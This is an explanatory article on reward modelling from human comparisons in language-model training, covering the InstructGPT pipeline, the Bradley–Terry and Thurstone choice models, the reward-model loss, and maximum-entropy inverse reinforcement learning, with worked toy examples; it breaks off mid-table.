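# Reward modelling from human comparisons as inverse reinforcement learning, and how it differs from behavioural cloning

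## What are reward modelling, inverse reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning?

Behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling are ways of training a machine on human data when nobody can write its goal as a formula. Behavioural cloning trains the machine to reproduce what people did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical measure of success, that would explain what people did. In language model development, reward modelling fits a scoring function to people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning can then train the machine to score higher on either function.

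Reward modelling, inverse reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning are all older than chatbots. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a driving system from 1988 that learned to steer by copying human drivers. Good driving is hard to express as a reward but easy to record. Learning from comparisons also began outside language. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this work as the primary reference for the field. Helpfulness in a written answer is, like good driving, hard to express as a reward. No one has a formula for it, but people can recognise it and some can produce it.

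### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of decisions. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Text generation fits this description. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt. An action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. In an example from Sun and van der Schaar, the state "The color of the sky" becomes "The color of the sky is" when the model picks "is", and the next step adds "blue". The process stops when the model picks an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

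Generating text is much easier than driving in one respect, because choosing a token always adds that token to the text, whereas the result of turning the wheel depends on the road and the other cars. But text generation has no built-in reward comparable to the rules that determine who wins in chess and Go, so developers have to get the reward from data.

A coarser description treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually adopts this description. In Lambert's account, one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, and the reward belongs to the answer as a whole. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard method learns its reward for whole answers but optimises token by token, so the learned score arrives only with the last token. The whole-answer description is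 usually enough for asking what reward a set of human choices can reveal, though the token description matters more when the question is how errors build up within an answer.

### Policy, reward, data and distance

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The language model in training is the policy. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one depending on everything before it:

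$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A reward function $r(x, y)$ gives a prompt and an answer a single number. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward over the prompts it will meet and the answers it will itself write:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the answers come from the policy. The true reward is whatever people actually value in an answer. A reward model, written $\hat r$, is a function fitted to data and meant to approximate the true reward.

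A demonstration is an answer that a person wrote as an example to follow. Together with its prompt $x$, the answer $y$ forms a pair $(x, y)$ with $y \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid x)$, where the "expert policy" $\pi_E$ describes how the people who wrote the answers tend to respond. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is a question about how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment, and the demonstration is a polite reply that apologises and promises a new date.

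A comparison records that a person preferred one answer to another for the same prompt, written $y_w \succ y_l$ given $x$ (the letters stand for "wins" and "loses"). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer. The record doesn't include a score for either answer, how strongly the person preferred one, or an ideal answer. Another person might have chosen differently, so methods for learning from comparisons treat each choice as partly random. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two answers'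 scores.

The last definition is a distance of sorts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two models is zero when they agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order. If one model gives two answers equal probability and another splits them 90% to 10%, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.51, using natural logarithms, and about 0.37 in the other direction. Both orders are used in training language models, but papers name them inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Zeng and colleagues call a divergence that starts from the policy being trained "forward", while Sun and van der Schaar call that order "reverse".

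### The usual pipeline and its data

The standard recipe has four stages, each using a different kind of data. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the usual reference case, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes it in detail.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. Hardly any of that text is included as an example of how an assistant should answer, so a pretrained model may not answer a question it is given. Lambert notes that a model asked for the capital of France may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

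Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on demonstrations. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts with written answers. Training raises the probability of the written answers, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y)\ \text{from demonstrations}}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

This is behavioural cloning under another name, with text in place of steering. It has the same best solution as minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence from the writers to the model. (Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, and Sun and van der Schaar count it as behavioural cloning too. The people whose behaviour it clones just happen to be everyone who wrote the training text.)

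In the third stage, the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them, to provide training data for the reward model. They ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons per ranking. The ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from the SFT models, and some came from later policies. Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model by taking an SFT model, removing its final layer and training it to output one number for a prompt and an answer. Even trained contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no reward model could have predicted every individual choice.

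Reinforcement learning is the last stage. It used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (here proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this loop can drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

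$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,\hat r(x, y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty: the larger it is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it changes to raise the score. The policy is the first argument of the divergence here, whereas in SFT it is the second.

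Developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers. Training recipes have become much more elaborate since 2022. Lambert describes current recipes that add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and some that train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Learning from comparisons is one of several components in these recipes, but the reward model and the penalised objective work much as they did in InstructGPT.

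### Two choices and four methods

These methods differ in two separate choices. The first is whether to use demonstrations or comparisons as data. The second is whether to fit the policy to the data directly, or to learn a reward first and then train the policy to score well on it. Together, these choices give four possible methods.

| | Fit the policy directly | Learn a reward, then train the policy on it |
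|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations** | Supervised fine-tuning (behavioural cloning) | Classical inverse reinforcement learning |
| **Comparisons** | Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |

The InstructGPT pipeline uses SFT, then RLHF. DPO uses the same comparisons as RLHF but fits the policy to them with a single loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage.

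Classical IRL is the least familiar of these approaches for language models, though researchers do use it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompts with example answers, then extracted a reward from the result. The reward for a token is its log-probability under the finished SFT model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training. Reinforcement learning on that reward, with the same prompts and no comparisons, produced policies that beat the SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks.

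The table's categories are less distinct than they look, because it sorts methods by what training fits explicitly, and a fitted model can also contain an implicit reward. Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the SFT objective is a special case of an IRL method, so an SFT model already has an implicit reward. A DPO model similarly has one, so Sun and van der Schaar list DPO next to RLHF among the methods with a learned reward.

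Much of the confusion about RLHF and imitation comes from comparing SFT with RLHF, which lie on the diagonal of this table and so differ in both data and route, and crediting the whole difference to one of the two. For example, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. But InstructGPT was trained using comparisons as well as a reward model and reinforcement learning, and on additional prompts, so we can't tell from the 73% whether the new data or the new route produced the gap. Zeng and colleagues give both kinds of explanation for why SFT alone generally does worse: comparisons are typically cheaper to collect than demonstrations, and the reward model together with reinforcement learning can lead a policy to good answers outside the SFT data.

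A fair test changes one thing at a time. Moving from SFT to DPO changes the data, but both methods fit the policy directly. Moving from DPO to RLHF on the same comparisons adds a separate reward model, which is then used to train the policy. It also changes the answers used in training, because ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set and RLHF trains on answers the policy has just written. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as the key distinction between SFT, which learns from answers that experts supplied, and reinforcement learning, which learns from the model's own.

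### A small example

In a toy numerical example, one prompt asks for an explanation of a difficult idea and has only three possible answers. A is correct and clear, B is correct but clumsy, and C is wrong. The true reward of each answer and how often human writers produce it are as follows.

| Answer | True reward | Share of human-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% |
| B | 1 | 60% |
| C | 0 | 30% |

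The writers would rather have written A, but A is hard to write, and most of them manage only B. Reading is easier than writing, so the same people may well pick A when shown both. Demonstrations from this group will therefore consist mostly of B, while comparisons can favour A. In practice nobody can see the middle column, so a method has to work from what people write or what they choose.

The example raises three questions that also apply to real language models. The first is whether a reward model fitted to people's choices among A, B and C recovers the rewards 2, 1 and 0 or only something related to them, and what it recovers if people choose in a way the model does not allow for. The second is how a policy that learns from those choices differs from one that copies the writers. The third is why the reinforcement learning stage should improve on fitting the policy directly to the comparisons,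 when it uses no human data beyond what the reward model was already fitted to.

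## How does the Bradley–Terry model turn choices into reward scores?

The Bradley–Terry model derives scores from how often people disagree. If everyone who compared A with B in the small example picked A, we would know that A is better but not by how much. If 73% pick A, we can also use the size of the majority, because a larger majority suggests a larger difference in value between the two answers. Converting the percentage into a difference in scores requires an assumption about why people disagree.

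The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed one in 1927. He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting samples or children's drawings. The same person, he noted, judges the same pair differently on different occasions, so the impression an item makes must fluctuate around some typical value. The person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, then the proportion $p$ of judgements that favour item 1 fixes the distance between the typical values $S_1$ and $S_2$:

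$$S_1 - S_2 = z(p)\,\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}.$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the spreads of the two impressions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both samples, which makes $\rho$ positive. If every pair has its own correlation, the unknowns always outnumber the observations, so Thurstone offered a series of simplifications. The simplest, his Case V, sets the correlation to zero and makes all the spreads equal. The distance is then about $1.41\,z(p)$, in units of that common spread.

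Thurstone meant his law for one observer who compares each pair many times. He thought it would also work for a group whose members each judge every pair once, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way". The data for language models usually have fewer judgements per pair than in either case, often only one.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that is easier to work with. (Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s, for rating players in tournaments.) Each item has a positive strength $v$, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$, so an item with twice its rival's strength wins two times in three. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, $v = e^{r}$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the form that reward modelling uses:

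$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

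In the small example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The formula then gives these rates:

| Pair | Difference in reward | How often people prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 73% |
| A and C | 2 | 88% |

A reward model has to go the other way, from rates to rewards. Solving the formula for the difference gives the logarithm of the odds:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

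For A against B, $\log(0.731/0.269)$ is 1. For A against C, $\log(0.881/0.119)$ is 2, which equals the sum of the steps from A to B and from B to C. If we set C's score to 0, B's score is 1 and A's is 2.

That last step was a free choice. If we add 5 to every score, they become 7, 6 and 5, and the chance of preferring A to B is $e^7/(e^7+e^6)$. The common factor $e^5$ cancels, so the chance is still 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general proof, in which the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Doubling the scores, however, would raise the chance to 88%.

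Thurstone's Case V model, which uses a normal curve, would have given nearly the same results here. If people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, Case V predicts that they prefer A to C 89% of the time and Bradley–Terry predicts 88%. The predictions differ more when one answer is much better than the other. For answers five of these 73% steps apart, Bradley–Terry implies that people pick the worse one about once in 150 comparisons, and Case V about once in 1,000.

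### Luce's axiom and what it rules out

Bradley and Terry assumed that items have strengths. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce asked what has to be true of people's choices for such strengths to exist. His condition, often called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. If $S$ is any set of options that contains $a$ and $b$, then

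$$\frac{P(a \text{ from } S)}{P(b \text{ from } S)} = \frac{P(a \text{ from } \{a,b\})}{P(b \text{ from } \{a,b\})}.$$

If this holds and every option has some chance of being picked, we can give any one option a strength of 1 and set the strength of each other option to its odds of being picked over that one. The probability of picking $a$ from $S$ is then the strength of $a$, written $v(a)$, divided by the sum of the strengths in $S$. Bradley–Terry is the case with two options.

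The axiom fails most plainly when some options are near-copies of one another. Offered only A and C, people pick C 12% of the time. If A′, a copy of A with one comma moved, is added with the same reward as A, Luce's formula cuts C's share to 6%. That is implausible, because the people who liked C best presumably still do, and A′ should take its share from A. The axiom also rules out decoy effects, in which a poor option makes a similar but better one look more attractive.

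Pairwise data have to satisfy a condition related to Luce's axiom, even though a comparison of two answers has no third option. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that the original axiom needs data on every possible set of options, and that a separate 1965 result by Luce and Patrick Suppes covers pure two-way choice. Under their product rule, odds multiply along a chain. In the example, the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 2.72, so the odds of A over C must be 2.72 × 2.72, or 7.39, which is a probability of 88%. This rule excludes cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also excludes some patterns that have a clear ranking. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C 95% of the time, no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits their choices. Real choices sometimes break these conditions.

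### Deriving the formula from noisy rewards

Thurstone had measured judgements, and he recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he did not think of predicting choices until about twenty years later. The economist Daniel McFadden made predicting choices his main problem in the 1970s. In ACCESS Magazine, he described drawing on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce to build practical models of how people choose among separate alternatives. His work helped to predict how many people would use public transport, according to the Nobel Prize's profile, *Daniel L. McFadden*.

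McFadden's models treat an option's utility as the sum of a random part and a part that depends on the option's attributes, such as its cost. The person chooses the option with the highest utility. Bradley and Terry gave each item its own free parameter, which can't be estimated for an item nobody has compared yet. A score that depends on attributes can also be computed for new items. This matters a great deal for language models because nearly every answer a policy writes is new.

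The logistic formula follows exactly if the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. A Gumbel draw $\varepsilon$ falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$, and its density is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$. Suppose a person sees A as worth $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ and B as worth $r_B + \varepsilon_B$, and picks the larger. Write $\Delta = r_A - r_B$. The person picks A when

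$$\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + \Delta.$$

Fix A's noise at some value $t$. The chance that B's noise is small enough is then $\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})$. Averaging over all the values that A's noise might take gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(t+\Delta)}\big)\, e^{-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}\big)\,dt = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}(1+e^{-\Delta})\big)\,dt.$$

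Now substitute $u = e^{-t}$, so that $du = -e^{-t}\,dt$ and $u$ runs from infinity down to zero. Only a simple exponential is left:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The same calculation gives Luce's formula when there are more than two options. If the noise were twice as large, the probability would be $\sigma(\Delta/2)$, so the scores measure differences in value in units set by the noise in people's judgement. A mood that raises both impressions equally cancels out in the comparison.

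The Gumbel shape is a convenience, and other assumptions lead to the same place. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, derives the formula without any noise distribution. He assumes Luce's independence condition, and also that choices don't depend on how the options are labelled, on the utilities of third options, or on adding the same amount to every utility. The exponential comes from the last of these. If an option's strength is some function $f$ of its utility, then $f(u+c)/f(w+c)$ must equal $f(u)/f(w)$ for every $c$, and the only well-behaved functions with that property are exponentials. (Breitmoser adds that typical experiments seem to violate the conditions on labelling and third options.)

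Economists call the two-option case a binary logit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies the standard reward model as one.

### The training loss and its gradient

With only three answers and plenty of votes, we could read the scores off the odds. A real data set has many thousands of prompts and few votes on each, so developers fit one function $\hat r_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, to all the comparisons at once. They look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Write $\Delta$ now for the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other one. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice:

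$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big), \qquad \Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Both forms appear in the literature, as Lambert notes, and they are the same function. Differentiating the second with respect to $\Delta$ gives $-e^{-\Delta}/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which equals $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big].$$

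A training step therefore raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other answer's score. Both changes are weighted by $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability the model assigned to the person choosing the other answer.

| $\Delta$ | Probability given to the actual choice | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.269 |
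| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently contribute little to training. Once the preferred answer's score is 5 higher than the other's, the pair has about a seventy-fifth of the weight of a pair with equal scores. The weight never reaches zero, but most of the training signal comes from pairs that the model gets wrong or can't separate.

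When people disagree about a pair, training settles on the score gap that predicts how often they choose each option. Suppose a share $p$ of them choose A over B. The average derivative of the loss with respect to A's lead is $\sigma(r_A - r_B) - p$, which is zero when the predicted rate matches the observed one. If 73% choose A, this happens at a lead of about 1. Each choice of A then has a weight of 0.27 and each choice of B has a weight of 0.73, so the two groups' total effects cancel.

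If everyone agrees on a pair, there is no such balance, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. Most pairs in a real data set have only one judgement, so they are always unanimous and, taken alone, would push their scores apart without limit. Sharing one set of parameters across all pairs is the main thing that prevents this, because a feature that wins in one comparison may lose in another. Developers also limit the training. Lambert reports that they usually make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Christiano and colleagues penalised large parameters, and tuned the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

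Large reward gaps are hard to measure. If 73 of 100 people prefer A and one of them changes their mind, the estimated gap falls from 0.99 to 0.94. If 99 of 100 prefer A, the same change lowers it from 4.6 to 3.9. Thurstone had seen the same problem, and gave lopsided proportions less weight when he fitted his scales.

A mistaken label has the opposite effect to a confident correct one. If the model is rightly sure that A is better and someone clicks on B by accident, that pair gets nearly the full weight. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to

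$$0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. Under this version, the weight of a pair with $\Delta = -5$ drops from 0.99 to about 0.11.

### From language model to reward model

The function $\hat r_\theta$ is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, as in InstructGPT. At each token, a language model computes a long vector of numbers called a hidden state. Its output layer converts that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a linear layer with a single output in its place, and the score is

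$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b,$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, and $w$ and $b$ are new parameters. The last token is the natural place to take the score from, because these models process text from left to right and only the final hidden state can reflect the whole answer.

The new layer is tiny. Liu, Shi and Sun list hidden states of 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. The constant $b$ doesn't affect training because it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels in their difference.

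If developers froze everything below the new layer, fitting the reward model would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states, as Liu and colleagues point out. The hidden state would supply the attributes, as fares and travel times do in a transport model, except that nobody chose what its 4,096 numbers represent. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the attributes change along with the weights on them.

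For each comparison, the training program runs the network once on the prompt with the preferred answer and once on the prompt with the other answer, using the same parameters. It computes the loss from the difference between the two scores and updates the parameters. The two answers never appear in the same input, so the architecture enforces the Bradley–Terry assumption that an answer's score doesn't depend on the alternative. It also means that the finished reward model can score a single answer, which the reinforcement learning stage requires.

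### Learning a reward for each step of a clip

Christiano and colleagues had a harder version of the problem. Their game-playing agents and simulated robots needed a reward at every step, but the human judges compared whole clips, each one to two seconds long. To connect the two, the researchers assumed that a person judges a clip by the sum of the rewards of its steps. If $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does, with a superscript for the clip, then

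$$\hat P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's total in place of a single score. The loss is also the same, except that a tie counts as half a win for each clip. The researchers left out pairs that a judge couldn't compare.

Judges don't mark which moment decided their choice, so per-step rewards have to be inferred from the steps that many clips have in common. Each comparison pushes up the reward of every step in the winning clip and pushes down the reward of every step in the losing one, all with the same weight. The pushes cancel out for steps that are equally common in winning and losing clips, while steps that occur mostly in winning clips end up with higher rewards.

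In an imaginary driving game, each step is overtaking, cruising or crashing. People prefer a clip with one overtake and two steps of cruising to a clip with three steps of cruising 73% of the time. Both clips contain two cruising steps, which cancel, so the model scores an overtake 1 higher than cruising. People also prefer three steps of cruising to a crash and two steps of cruising 88% of the time, so a crash scores 2 lower than cruising. If cruising scores 0, a clip with one step of each kind totals −1. The model predicts that people will prefer this clip to three steps of cruising only 27% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. This only works if the steps appear in different combinations. If every overtake came with a blast of the horn, it would be impossible to tell from the comparisons how much of the reward was for the overtake and how much was for the horn.

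Summing the rewards over a clip assumes that people don't care when something happens within it, so the model doesn't fit a judge who cares mostly about how the clip ends. Christiano and colleagues mention that the model could instead discount rewards by their timing. When clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the model's predictions, and the researchers rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them.

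The length of the clips was a compromise. On the simulated robots, comparisons of single frames were much less informative, so the same results would have required many more of them. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Judges needed some time just to understand what was happening in a short clip, while for longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held.

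Reward models for text usually score the whole answer as a single step, so the sum of rewards has only one term. If a particular sentence made answer A clearer than answer B, that sentence gets no separate reward.

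## Is fitting a reward model to comparisons a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

Like inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), fitting a reward model to comparisons infers a reward from what people choose. But IRL methods usually learn from people carrying out a task and have to account for how they plan ahead, whereas comparing two finished answers involves no planning. Researchers disagree about whether the term IRL should cover both cases.

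### The original problem

Stuart Russell introduced IRL in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He and Andrew Ng then defined the task in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formally defines the problem as finding the reward function that best explains an expert's policy or a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. The learner knows the possible states and actions and the probability that each action leads to each next state, but not the reward. The survey gives the example of a self-driving car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The car could infer how people weigh speed against safety from recordings of earlier drivers on the same slip road.

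The car could also copy those drivers directly, but there are reasons to learn a reward from them instead. One is that rewards are hard to write by hand. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, then find that it pulls in too close to the car behind, and fixing each such problem takes more tuning. Arora and Doshi trace another reason to Russell: a reward is a compact statement of what an agent wants, and it transfers to new settings better than a policy does. If the environment changes slightly, a copied policy may become useless, but the reward still applies, and the learner can use it to plan again. Russell and Ng also had a scientific use in mind, finding out what reward an animal or other natural system is pursuing.

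In a well-known early success of inverse reinforcement learning, researchers taught a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. They inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then trained the helicopter by reinforcement learning on the resulting reward. RLHF has the same two stages, but the reward is inferred from labellers' choices instead of a pilot's flights.

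Russell and Ng also found that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the expert does. They suggested picking a reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives as widely as possible. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any IRL method also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how behaviour depends on the reward. Russell and Ng assumed that the expert behaves optimally. Real drivers take wrong turns, and under that assumption a single wrong turn can rule out the correct reward.

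### Maximum-entropy IRL and its difficult sum

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced optimal behaviour with noisy behaviour. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about when they choose a route. Let $\tau$ be a route and $R_\theta(\tau)$ its total reward, added up over the road segments it uses. When actions have certain outcomes, as turns in a road network do, the model gives each route the probability

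$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}.$$

Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route 2.72 times as likely. The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Many distributions over routes match the drivers' average behaviour, such as their miles of motorway and number of left turns. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those averages. Fitting the model means finding the $\theta$ that makes the recorded routes most probable.

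The hard part is $Z(\theta)$, which adds up a term for every route the driver could have taken. Suppose a trip has 20 stretches, and on each stretch the driver can take either of two parallel streets. That makes $2^{20}$ routes, or about a million, and every extra stretch doubles the number. Fortunately the two streets meet again at the end of each stretch, so the sum factorises. If the streets on stretch $i$ have rewards $a_i$ and $b_i$, then

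$$Z = \prod_{i=1}^{20}\big(e^{a_i} + e^{b_i}\big),$$

which takes only 40 exponentials. Ziebart and colleagues used a more general version of this shortcut, called dynamic programming, which works backwards from the destination and computes a subtotal for each place on the map. Their map of Pittsburgh had more than 300,000 road segments. To save more time, they also limited the sum to a smaller class of reasonably good routes.

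The recordings covered 25 drivers and more than 100,000 miles. The researchers fitted the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Other IRL methods scored between 75% and 78%, so most of the improvement came from learning a reward, and the maximum-entropy formula added a little more.

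Dynamic programming doesn't help with text in the way it does with roads, where different routes can meet again. With text, the state is everything written so far, so two answers that begin differently never reach the same state and share no subtotals. Zeng and colleagues give the size of Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{510}$ answers of 100 tokens each. Nobody can compute the sum over that many answers exactly for an arbitrary reward.

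### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common description for many kinds of human feedback. In their account, a person who gives feedback chooses an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and is more likely to choose options with higher reward:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\alpha r(c')}}.$$

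A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The constant $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The choice is random when $\alpha$ is zero, and the person almost always picks the best option when $\alpha$ is large. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the same maximum-entropy principle, for someone whose choices are on average a fixed amount worse than the best option.

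The set of options is sometimes only implied. For example, someone who hits a robot's off switch could have left the robot alone instead. Jeon and colleagues translate each option into something the robot does. Hitting the switch becomes what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and leaving the robot alone becomes the path it was about to follow. Hitting the switch is then evidence that standing still has the higher reward.

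Demonstrations and comparisons need no such translation, because the options are already trajectories or answers. For a prompt $x$, they look like this:

| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Set of options | Every possible answer | The two answers on the screen |
| Who determines the set | The learner has to assume it | The developers |
| Probability of the recorded choice | $\dfrac{e^{\alpha r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\alpha r(x,y')}}$ | $\dfrac{e^{\alpha r(x,y_w)}}{e^{\alpha r(x,y_w)} + e^{\alpha r(x,y_l)}}$ |
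| Terms in the denominator | More than $10^{510}$ for answers of 100 tokens | 2 |

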